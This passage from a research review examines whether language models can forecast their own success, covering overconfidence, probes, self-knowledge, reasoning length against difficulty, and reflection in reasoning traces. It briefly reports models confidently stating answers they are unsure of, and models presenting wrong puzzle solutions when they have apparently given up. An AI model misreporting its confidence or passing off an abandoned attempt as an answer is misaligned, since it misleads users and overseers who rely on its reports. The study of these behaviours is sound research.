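*Blind Spots* (2026) covers models from later in the year on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer terminal. It gives figures for three models. The best forecaster, GLM-5.2, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell. Part of the difference between models may be simple arithmetic, because if two models give the same forecast,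 the one that solves fewer tasks overestimates by more.

### What overconfidence costs

Barkan and colleagues also tested whether forecasts affect decisions. They offered each model nine programming contracts in turn, each paying $1 for a correct solution and costing $1 for a failed one. If the probability of success is p, the expected profit is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 dollars, so a model maximizing expected profit should accept when p is above 0.5. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. A model that estimates p at 0.8 every time will therefore accept every contract and earn about nothing on average.

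The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. In Nelson and Narens's terms, control followed monitoring, and the errors came from monitoring. This suggests that the stated probabilities influence decisions, but the evidence is weaker than that from Kumaran and colleagues' intervention, because the same features of a task could have influenced both the forecast and the decision.

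Each model saw the results of its earlier contracts, so it could learn from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first but only about half by the fifth, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profits stayed near zero. Sonnet 3.5's ranking of tasks did not improve, so its gain came from accepting fewer contracts.

Accepting fewer contracts helps a model only if it ranks them better than chance. Suppose it earns $1 for each contract it solves and loses $1 for each it fails, and it can solve 50 out of 100. If it accepts all 100, it breaks even. If it accepts only the 50 it rates highest, and 32 of those are solvable, it makes $32 − $18 = $14. If it refuses 50 at random, its expected profit is still zero.

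Models face a similar choice when they can decline a factual question. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, a 2026 model, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on questions it must answer from memory. The newer model gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. If the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the additional answers were wrong at least as often as they were right. A user who can easily check answers might still prefer the newer model.

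Models sometimes give an answer without saying that they are unsure of it. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5, another of its recent models, confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. A better internal estimate would not fix these cases, because the error is in what the model reports.

### Confidence during a long task

Working on a task did not reliably improve models' forecasts of their own success in a study by Barkan and colleagues. They gave ten models 499 software tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and asked for a new estimate of the chance of success after every call. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Just four of the ten models ranked tasks by likelihood of success significantly better in their final estimates, made after submitting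 the work, than in their first. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

The Sonnet models' estimates first got better at ranking the tasks they would solve above those they would fail, then got worse. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which improved the ranking. On tasks they went on to fail, it rose more slowly but kept rising, and by the later steps the ranking was worse than at the start.

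Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell as an attempt progressed. They had a model estimate the chance that an attempt would succeed when it was a quarter, half and three-quarters complete. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, ending below its true success rate of 27%. It fell slightly more on successful attempts than on failures, so the drop did not help identify which attempts would fail. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates also fell without becoming more informative. Only Gemini 3 Pro's estimates became better at separating successes from failures, with AUROC rising from 0.49, about chance, to 0.64.

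The two experiments used different models and different prompts. Kaddour and colleagues asked the judge to look for signs of confusion, which may have biased the judge against any unfinished attempt.

### Asking about difficulty or effort instead

"How likely are you to succeed?" may be a poor question. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) instead had models rank four exam questions by how hard each would be for them. They then ran each model on the questions and measured the share of pairs it had ranked in the right order. Larger models scored around 70% and smaller ones around 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Reasoning models averaged 68.3% and their non-reasoning counterparts 68.7%.

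These scores depend mostly on predicting which reply will be longer, more than on predicting which will be correct. A wrong answer counted as harder than a right one, but if both answers were right or both wrong, the longer one counted as harder. The reasoning models answered 88.2% of the questions correctly, so if errors are independent, only about 21% of pairs (2 × 0.882 × 0.118) contain one right and one wrong answer. For the non-reasoning models, which answered 80.1% correctly, the figure is about 32%.

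In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, attempt 38 kinds of task. The models then rated each attempt from 1 to 10 on seven scales, including confidence, the effort the task had required, their ability to do it, and how pleasant it was. Effort and ability ratings usually separated right answers from wrong ones better than confidence did, and attempts rated as high effort tended to be wrong. Pleasantness and the other emotional scales added little.

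On average, the best scale for each model beat confidence by 7 to 10 points of AUROC (one point is 0.01). That overstates what a user would gain, because the best scale was chosen after the results were known. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also trained a predictor on all seven ratings. It beat confidence alone by 5 to 11 points for the three closed models and by 11 to 17 points for the nine open-weight ones. Averaging the seven ratings did worse than confidence alone.

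The finding is useful whatever the cause, since asking for another rating takes very little extra compute. It doesn't show that the models have a sense of effort, because each model's answer is already in the prompt when it gives its rating, and any reader could see a long or tangled answer as a warning sign. This explanation fits the results, in which effort ratings worked best on tasks that need reasoning, where the answers contain the most working, while ability and confidence ratings worked better on recall.

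### Training a model to forecast its accuracy

If models forecast badly when asked, training might teach them to do better. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) examined what such training teaches. They tested ten open-weight models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models answered without written working, which makes the success rate on a question easy to measure exactly, because it is the probability the model gives to the correct option.

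The researchers first asked each model to state its expected accuracy on each question. The correlation between stated and actual accuracy averaged 0.04, which is almost no relationship. They then trained a small set of additional weights together with a linear readout from the last layer to predict the accuracy. On whole topics kept out of training, the correlation averaged 0.73, and it improved for every model and every dataset.

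Some of that improvement may come from the change of format. The first figure was measured on a number the model wrote, and the second on a readout from its activations, which may have contained some of the information all along. The result also falls short of a model that reports on itself, because the network can't answer questions while the additional weights are active.

The more important finding is what the readout learned. Yax and colleagues compared it with the model's accuracy and with its output consistency, which they define as

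C = 1 − H / ln M, with H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability that the model gives to option j and M is the number of options. C is 1 if the model always picks the same option and 0 if it picks evenly among them. Three invented questions with four options each show how far it can part from accuracy:

| Question | Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Correct option | Accuracy | Output consistency |
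|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | A | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | C | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | A | 0.40 | 0.08 |

On question 2, the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time. A readout that tracks consistency therefore gives question 2 about the same score as question 1 and a much higher score than question 3, even though the model is forty times as likely to be right on question 3 as on question 2.

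The readouts behaved similarly on medical questions. For Qwen3.5-9B, the readout's correlation was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high scores to many questions that the model almost always got wrong, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of chance. On arithmetic, however, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99.

This is probably because the arithmetic test was close to the training questions. Its sums fell between easier and harder ones in the training data, whereas a medical topic such as ophthalmology was new. When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained readouts on science or medicine, the forecasts also tracked consistency more closely than accuracy. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the forecast tracked consistency rather than accuracy.

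Training rewards this shortcut. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on one option for each of a set of questions and is right on 80% of them. The correct option then gets a probability of 0.97 when the model is right and 0.01 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.78. A readout that can't tell the two groups apart minimises its squared error by predicting 0.78 for every question, which is 0.19 too low when the model is right and 0.77 too high when it is wrong. To do better, the readout must learn where the model makes consistent mistakes. Yax and colleagues found that this knowledge appears later in training and hardly generalises beyond similar questions.

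*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested probes trained to predict whether a finished answer is correct, using cases where a model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. The probes often scored the endorsed wrong answers higher than the rejected right ones. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, the part of the probes' signal that carried over between mathematics and factual recall matched the model's own judgement rather than the answer's correctness.

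Yax and colleagues argue that a model may be unable to detect some of its confident errors, because it can be as confident in a false belief as in a true one. This is plausible when the model recalls an answer without working it out. The argument is weaker for problems whose answers can be checked, such as multiplication, where the last digit of the product is easy to verify. Their experiment excludes such checks by design.

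### Does a model know more about itself than another model could?

A good forecast does not require self-knowledge. A teacher who has marked a student's homework for a year can often say which exam questions the student will fail. A model has *privileged access* if it has information about itself that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) defines introspection as requiring privileged access, and argues that a model should be better at reporting its own state than another model that sees the same prompt and output.

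The best-known evidence against privileged access in success forecasts comes from Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*. They trained Llama3-70B to predict which questions it would answer correctly in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and trained Qwen2.5-72B to predict the same thing about Llama. Llama's predictions were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2%. But this comparison is a weak test of privileged access. Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly, so always predicting a correct answer would have been about as accurate as either model's predictions.

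Their other results give stronger support for using a different model as the judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on graded answers from eight models, then had it judge whether new answers were correct. Its AUROC on answers by Llama-3.1-8B was 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on Llama's answers. The general predictor had seen far more examples, but most came from other models, which means that much of what it learned must apply to models in general. It was also well calibrated on MMLU, with an expected calibration error of about 0.02, but on a new dataset it needed recalibration with a small graded sample.

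Some evidence suggests that a model's forecasts reflect more than a question's general difficulty. Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average forecast, P(IK), was 46.3% on the questions only it could answer and 40.8% on those only model B could. Model B's averages were 47.7% on its own questions and 40.9% on model A's. If both forecasts reflected only general difficulty, they should have favoured the same set of questions. Similarly, Ashuach and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own activations on factual questions, but none in mathematics.

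A model's advantage over other models in predicting itself is largest when it predicts its behaviour rather than whether it will be right. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o on similar examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama with 31.8%. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o.

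Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about its earlier behaviour. The researchers suggest that it internally computes the start of its reply and from that derives the property it was asked about.

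This ability is limited. Before the fine-tuning, the models were about as accurate as a baseline that always guesses the most common answer. Even afterwards, they could not beat that baseline on properties of long replies, including length, which decides most pairs in Ezra and colleagues' ranking test. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it (74.5% against 76.5%).

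*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that when models from two different families gave the same answer, a model's own explanation helped predict its behaviour in other cases more than the other model's explanation did. Reasoning models may have this advantage because they have seen their own chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason at length, had it too.

These results are compatible if a model has some advantage over other models in predicting what it will answer, but little in predicting whether that answer is correct. A model's answer depends only on the model, but whether it is correct also depends on the world, and models trained on similar text tend to make the same mistakes. This would also explain why output consistency is the signal that carries over to new topics in Yax and colleagues' experiment. The explanation could be tested by training one model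 to predict a second model's output consistency. If it is right, the first model should do clearly worse than the second does at predicting its own consistency, even on mathematics questions where both predict the second model's correctness equally well.

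## Whether models reason longer on problems that are harder for them

A person who expects a problem to be hard usually allows more time for it. A reasoning model could do the same, because it can end its chain of thought after a hundred tokens or ten thousand. Researchers often treat *reasoning length*, the number of tokens before the final answer, as a sign of how hard the model judges a problem to be. Length is also a form of control in Nelson and Narens's sense. If a model reasoned longer on problems it was likely to fail, that would suggest its judgement affects what it does as well as what it says.

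In most experiments, harder problems do get longer reasoning. But this can happen without any judgement of difficulty.

### Other reasons why hard problems take longer

One reason models reason longer on harder problems is that many of these problems need more steps. Adding fifty numbers takes longer than adding five, even for someone who never makes a mistake. *Critical Thinking* (2025) varied the number of steps directly, using tasks that amount to simulating a simple machine with a fixed set of states. The reasoning length that gave the best accuracy rose strongly with the number of steps the machine ran, but hardly at all with its number of possible states.

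In *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on solved almost every problem in a set of simple computational tasks, but its reasoning grew in proportion to the size of the problem. Its risk of failure barely changed, so the extra length must have reflected the amount of work. On tasks that models could do without reasoning, such as finding a maximum, length stayed flat as the problems grew. Adjusting length this way is sensible, but it doesn't require a model to estimate its chance of success.

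Failed attempts also tend to be less direct. A model that makes a mistake may backtrack or try several approaches, so its reasoning can grow longer without it having foreseen the difficulty. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) sorted questions into three groups by the model's success rate. Reasoning was longer in the harder groups, but within each group, correct attempts were shorter than incorrect ones.

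A third possibility is that a model imitates the length of the reasoning it saw in training. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), reasoning length rose with the complexity of problems that resembled the training data, but the relationship disappeared on problems with a different structure. The model wrote at great length even on some of these that needed very little computation.

*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a model as the length of the shortest chain of thought that is enough for a correct answer. This definition helps separate necessary reasoning from padding, but because it measures difficulty by length, it can't help test whether models write more when they are more likely to fail.

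### Problems that only one of two models finds easy

A better test compares problems that a model always solves, so failed attempts don't affect the lengths. Su, Healey and colleagues did this in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) with two small reasoning models, DeepScaleR and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation, each with 1.5 billion parameters. Each model attempted every problem ten times, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens per attempt. They counted a problem as easy for a model if all ten attempts were right, and as hard if all ten were wrong.

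The researchers then compared the problems that both models found easy with those that only one did:

| Average tokens | Easy for both | Easy only for this model | Easy only for the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 1,015 | 1,349 | 1,280 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | 1,691 | 2,833 | 2,962 |
| DeepSeek distillation, GSM8K | 597 | 556 | 632 |
| DeepSeek distillation, MATH | 2,323 | 3,126 | 4,012 |

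Seven of the eight differences from the "easy for both" column are statistically significant. The exception is the distillation's fall from 597 to 556 tokens (p = 0.18). Its rise to 632 is barely significant (p = 0.03), and the other six p-values are below one in a billion.

DeepScaleR solved the problems in the middle column, which the other model struggled with, ten times out of ten. It did the same on the problems both models found easy, but it wrote 33% more on the middle group in GSM8K and 68% more in MATH. So length responds to small increases in difficulty, at least in this range. It is less clear that length responds to how hard the problems are for DeepScaleR itself, since its measured success rate was the same in both groups. Its true success rates may still differ, because a rate as low as 0.74 would produce ten successes in a row 5% of the time. But a simpler explanation is that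 the problems the other model struggled with also needed more steps.

On hard problems the pattern breaks down:

| Average tokens | Hard for both | Hard only for the other model | Hard only for this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, GSM8K | 2,752 | 3,077 | 3,827 |
| DeepScaleR, MATH | 5,846 | 6,646 | 5,240 |
| DeepSeek distillation, GSM8K | 1,253 | 1,492 | 1,001 |
| DeepSeek distillation, MATH | 6,500 | 5,412 | 7,387 |

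A model that recognised which problems it couldn't solve, and put more effort into them, would write more on the problems in the first column, which it never solved, than on those in the second, which it sometimes solved. On MATH, the distillation wrote more on the problems it never solved (p = 0.00002), but DeepScaleR wrote less (p = 0.0000003). On GSM8K, both models wrote less on the problems they never solved, but neither difference is significant (p = 0.10 and 0.22). Su and colleagues conclude that models do not consistently recognise added difficulty once a problem is beyond their ability.

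On MATH, both models wrote least on the problems that were hard only for DeepScaleR, more on those that were hard for both, and most on those that were hard only for the distillation, even though the two models' success rates put these groups in different orders. This is what one would expect if length depends mainly on the problem.

The distilled model averaged 7,387 tokens on the problems that were hard only for it, so many of its attempts probably reached the token limit before giving an answer. Some of those problems may count as hard only because the model ran out of tokens. It is also unknown how much longer the reasoning would have been without the limit.

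### Human difficulty or the model's own risk of failure?

Lugoloobi and colleagues, whose probes on GPT-OSS-20B appear in an earlier section, go further and conclude that reasoning length reflects how hard people find a problem, not how likely the model is to fail. They grouped AMC problems by the length of the model's output and compared the groups on human difficulty, the model's success rate and the success the probe predicted. Problems with longer outputs were harder for people at all three effort settings, and this relationship was stronger at higher effort.

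But the same analysis found that longer outputs also went with lower success, both measured and predicted. The model is more likely to fail on problems that people find hard, so length could rise with human difficulty only because it rises with the model's risk of failure, or the reverse.

To separate them, one can calculate a *partial correlation*, which measures how strongly two quantities are related once a third is held fixed. For length L, the model's failure rate F and human difficulty H, it is

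r(L,F given H) = [r(L,F) − r(L,H)·r(H,F)] / √[(1 − r(L,H)²)(1 − r(H,F)²)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reasoning length correlates with human difficulty at 0.60, and human difficulty correlates with model failure at 0.45. If length correlates with failure at 0.27, the partial correlation controlling for human difficulty is zero, and human difficulty accounts for the whole relationship. If length correlates with failure at 0.50, the partial correlation is 0.32, and length also tracks the model's own risk of failure. Both cases would produce the pattern that Lugoloobi and colleagues describe, and they don't report the partial correlation, which would distinguish the two cases.

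Even that calculation would be biased towards human difficulty, because the success rates are noisier than the measure of human difficulty. At high effort, the success rate was probably five out of five on a large share of the problems. Since it doesn't vary among those problems, differences in length there can only be related to human difficulty.

The claim may still be partly right. DeepScaleR's longer reasoning on problems it always solved supports it, as does GPT-5.2's on tasks where it hardly ever failed. But the data do not support the idea that reasoning length is unrelated to the model's own risk of failure.

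The same ambiguity affects a result for a more recent frontier model, Gemini 3 Pro. *m2sv* (2026) tests whether models can match a street-level photograph to a map, and measures human difficulty by how long people take. Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning grew steadily longer as the problems got harder for people. But its accuracy also dropped towards chance on the hardest group, so the problems were getting harder for the model too.

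### Making a problem look easier from the inside

Lugoloobi and Russell tested whether an internal difficulty signal affects how long a model reasons. As the model wrote, they replaced its activations h with h + αw, where w is the weight vector of a human-difficulty probe. Negative values of α push the activations towards "easy" and positive values towards "hard". They tried values of α from −3 to +3 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using 500 MATH problems.

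Pushing towards "easy" shortened the answers and improved accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, with the best results at −3. Pushing towards "hard" lengthened the answers and mostly lowered accuracy, though at +1 it improved accuracy on hard questions.

So the direction affects the model's behaviour as well as being readable by a probe, but it is much less clear that steering works by changing the model's estimate of difficulty. If steering made the model treat every problem as easy and reduce its effort to match, the model would probably do worse on the hard ones, but it did better.

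The paper's example suggests that steering may mainly stop the model from getting stuck in loops. The problem asks how many positive numbers have a sum of 96, a sum of squares of 144 and a sum of cubes of 216. Without steering, the model repeated a single word until it reached the maximum length. With α = −3, it gave the correct answer, 64. Preventing such loops would both shorten the output and raise accuracy, whatever the direction represents.

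Steering towards "easy" also made the model write more Python code. Writing code could help the model organise a calculation even though nothing ran the code. The increase may also mean that the direction partly captures a style of answering. The experiment did not include a comparison with random directions of the same size, and that comparison proved important when Lee and colleagues intervened on attention heads. The researchers who ran the steering experiment say that its effects may be specific to this model.

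A related experiment on reasoning models gave nearly the opposite result. *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identified a direction in the activations linked to the amount of reasoning. Steering against it shortened the chain of thought and generally lowered accuracy, so the activations can carry a signal that sets reasoning length. The drop in accuracy makes it more likely that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved because it stopped repeating itself, not because it reasoned less. One could test this by repeating the steering experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and counting only the problems on which the unsteered model finished its answer.

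### When a model calls a problem simple

Some models comment on a problem's difficulty before solving it, for example by saying "This looks like a simple problem". Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models*, checked whether such comments lead to shorter answers. Their benchmark has 422 very easy questions in English and Chinese, which four ordinary models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered correctly in all 30 attempts.

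Reasoning models wrote far more than these questions needed. The 28 reasoning models averaged 578 tokens per answer, compared with 42 for the ordinary models. Claude Sonnet 4 used 166, Gemini 2.5 Flash 309 and DeepSeek-R1 646. Most of the difference came from the reasoning models going over the question again after they had reached a correct answer (see the next section).

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o check whether the opening of each response called the question easy. In 18 of 23 models, the responses that did were longer on average than that model's responses overall. Their token choices were also less predictable. The researchers suggest that the models may doubt their first impression and explore more as a result.

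Answers that begin with "this is simple" could be longer because of the questions that prompt the remark. Models commented on difficulty most often in reasoning questions, and in English the answers to these averaged 714 tokens, compared with 634 for all categories. A fair comparison would use repeated attempts at the same question, some with the remark and some without. Every question in the benchmark is also easy, so the remark can reflect only small differences in difficulty. The finding is good evidence that calling a question easy doesn't reliably shorten the answer, but weak evidence that it makes the answer longer.

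### Falling effort on the hardest puzzles

Puzzles let researchers raise the difficulty in small steps without changing the rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues used four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 need 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom.

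The researchers tested five reasoning models or settings, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. As the puzzles grew, the models at first reasoned for longer while their accuracy declined. Near the point where accuracy collapsed to zero, they began to reason for less time, although they were mostly far below their token limits. This drop in reasoning length was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the drop as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales with difficulty.

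*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) raises two main objections, the first about the length of the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, a full solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks would exceed a 64,000-token limit. However, the models began to fail at around 8 disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen therefore argues that models choose to stop early, and cites outputs stating that the list will be cut short to keep it from getting too long. When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though in a small number of trials.

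In reply, Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first wrong move usually comes early, for example at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks. This rules out the token limit as the direct cause, but it doesn't fully answer the point about choice, because a model that chooses not to work through hundreds of moves may also work carelessly on the first forty.

The second objection is right about River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. These have no solution when the boat holds three people, so the original tests wrongly penalized models for failing to solve them. Shojaee and colleagues have since limited the analysis to five pairs or fewer, and note that most models already failed at three pairs.

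Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The formula in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) gives 2²⁰¹ possible arrangements for 100 pairs, so the number of arrangements is a poor measure of difficulty here. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where few safe moves are available. The model used the most tokens on those cases, so on this puzzle it reasoned longer where it failed more often.

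Gemini was asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, which removes the problem of long answers. It still began to fail at around 8 disks, and its tokens per request also fell. When two copies of the model worked on the puzzle together, they failed with as few as 4 disks but kept using many tokens, often moving the same disks back and forth. So even on the same puzzle, the same model does not always use fewer tokens when it fails.

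Whether a fall in effort is a mistake depends on what more effort would achieve. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, describe the ideal as choosing the number of tokens n that maximises

U(n) = P(correct | n) − λC(n)

where C(n) is the cost of n tokens and λ sets how much that cost matters. A model should keep reasoning until a few more tokens add less to its chance of success than they cost. Wu and colleagues assume that harder problems always gain at least as much from extra tokens as easier ones. This can't hold for problems that the model will fail however long it reasons. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length made little difference to accuracy on the easiest and the hardest questions, and mattered mainly on those that the model sometimes solved.

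The best length should therefore rise with difficulty and then fall, as the models' actual length did in the puzzles and in most of Su and colleagues' data, where average length peaked at a low but non-zero success rate. A model that stops early on a problem it cannot solve saves tokens. Shojaee and colleagues found that models still failed on the largest puzzles when given more attempts or when the prompt included the solution algorithm, which suggests that more effort of the same kind would have achieved little. Testing whether the models stopped too soon would require making them reason for longer past the collapse point and checking whether accuracy recovers. It would also be better if a model that gives up said so instead of presenting a wrong list of moves as its answer.

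### Training models to match length to difficulty

Several recent methods use the model's own success rate to teach it how long to reason. CODA, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, builds on GRPO. For each training problem the model writes 16 answers, and the share that are right is its success rate s. An answer then earns the reward

r = c · [1 + (0.2·w_hard − 0.2·w_easy) · σ(z)]

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, z is the answer's length relative to the other 15 in standard deviations, and σ maps z into the range from 0 to 1. The weight w_easy is zero until s reaches 0.75 and then rises to 1 at s = 1. The weight w_hard is 1 at s = 0 and falls to zero at s = 0.25.

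If the model solves a problem in 15 of 16 attempts, w_easy is 0.75. A right answer one standard deviation longer than average then gets a reward of 0.89, and one that is one standard deviation shorter gets 0.96, so training favours the shorter answer. If the model solves the problem in only 2 of 16 attempts, w_hard is 0.5. The longer answer then gets 1.07 and the shorter one 1.03, so training favours the longer answer. Wrong answers get no reward at any length. The researchers found that rewarding length in wrong answers made the model write more without improving its accuracy.

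The results below compare CODA with ordinary GRPO, which rewards only correctness, for a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Test set | Tokens, GRPO | Tokens, CODA | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, CODA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 722 | 168 | 90.9% | 90.5% |
| MATH | 2,774 | 1,914 | 85.3% | 85.1% |
| AMC 2023 | 6,042 | 4,809 | 67.2% | 69.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 9,618 | 8,863 | 25.8% | 25.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 9,391 | 8,650 | 19.6% | 20.8% |
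| Average of all eight sets | 4,128 | 3,276 | 62.7% | 63.2% |

CODA used 77% fewer tokens than GRPO on GSM8K and 8% fewer on AIME, with almost no loss of accuracy on any test set. The loss on AIME 2024 was one attempt out of 240. However, CODA did not make this model reason longer on hard problems, since it used fewer tokens than GRPO on all eight test sets. The gain came from cutting unnecessary tokens on easy problems. A plain length penalty saved more tokens, with an average of 2,717, but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell to 22.1%. Even this drop could be chance, because that contest has only 30 problems.

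Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, used a simpler rule that penalises every token more heavily the higher the model's success rate on the problem. This roughly halved DeepScaleR's token use without a significant loss of accuracy. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) also relaxes its length penalty on hard problems, but only for right answers. Wrong answers close to the maximum length get the full penalty, which discourages long, unproductive reasoning.

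These methods train on the model's own success rate, but the trained model's reasoning length may not follow that rate. The model has no success rate for a new problem, so it must judge the difficulty from the text. It could learn to recognise the kinds of problems it tends to fail, or it could learn to use more tokens on contest problems than on grade-school ones. Averages over whole test sets can't show which of these it has learned.

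Xiang and colleagues come closer to testing this by sorting problems by each model's own solve rate. After training, DeepScaleR used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times. But they pooled three test sets of very different difficulty, so a model that only distinguished types of problem would also have a high ratio. The ratio also rises if the model uses fewer tokens on easy problems, even if it uses no more on hard ones.

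A model from another group reached a ratio of 4.57 with a training penalty that does not use the success rate. The penalty applied only to correct answers that were longer than average. Few answers to a hard problem are correct, so the penalty seldom applies there, and the method favours long reasoning on hard problems without measuring difficulty. Zhang and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with the same method. It used 62% fewer tokens than the original model on their very easy questions and 23% fewer on AIME 2024, and its accuracy improved on both.

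Other training methods make the wrong cuts, shortening outputs more on hard problems than on easy ones. Laser-D, one of the methods Zhang and colleagues tested, cut the same model's tokens by 53% on AIME 2024 but only 28% on the very easy questions. Fine-tuning can even remove the link between length and difficulty. In *m2sv*, small Qwen models trained on the map task became more accurate but wrote about the same amount for every problem.

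A direct test of whether reasoning length depends on a model's own success rate would use pairs of models with different strengths. If it does, then among problems that are equally hard for people and equally long to solve, each model should reason longer on those it tends to fail but can sometimes solve. In Su and colleagues' comparison, the closest to such a test so far, the two models' reasoning lengths mostly rose and fell together.

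## Checking an answer while still reasoning

Some of a model's reasoning may be reflection on an answer it has already found. To measure how much, and whether that reflection fixes anything, researchers have to locate each point where the model states an answer and see whether the next answer differs. The total length of the reasoning doesn't show either of these things.

### Splitting a trace into answers

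Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, gave a second language model the problem and the numbered lines of the reasoning, and had it list every line that states a candidate answer. Each stretch from one candidate to the next counts as one reflection. A rule-based checker then marks each candidate right or wrong. Suppose a model working on 4,837 × 6,294 states four candidates:

| Candidate | Answer | Correct? | Change from the one before |
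|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,444,076 | no | |
| 2 | 30,444,076 | no | wrong to the same wrong answer |
| 3 | 30,444,078 | yes | wrong to right |
| 4 | 30,444,078 | yes | right to right |

A model can also change a right answer to a wrong one, or one wrong answer to another. Kang and colleagues call a reflection confirmatory if it keeps a right answer or repeats the same wrong one, and corrective if it changes a wrong answer to a right one. Even in this example, where reflection corrected the answer, two of the three reflections are confirmatory.

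Human annotators checked 426 candidates from 100 traces and accepted 94% of them. The method ignores any checking that a model does before its first candidate, so a "first try" may contain thousands of tokens of doubt and backtracking. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) treats this earlier checking as a separate kind of reflection.

### How often reflection repairs an answer

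Kang and colleagues analysed 3,427 traces from each of eight open-weight models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of competition mathematics. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and the corrective ones were mostly under 2%. By their figures, reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. (The token counts in their appendix give a somewhat lower range, 15% to 41%.)

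Most reflections start from a right answer, so the 2% figure understates how useful reflection is. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the strongest of the eight models, was right 89.1% of the time on its first candidate answer and 90.6% of the time on its final answer. This 1.5-point gain reduced its errors by about 14%.

Averaging their results over the eight models shows large differences between the test sets:

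| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | Olympiad Bench | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers per trace | 3.7 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Tokens up to the first candidate | 9,701 | 11,061 | 5,687 | 6,348 | 2,289 |
| Tokens of reflection | 2,782 | 2,703 | 2,649 | 2,883 | 2,063 |
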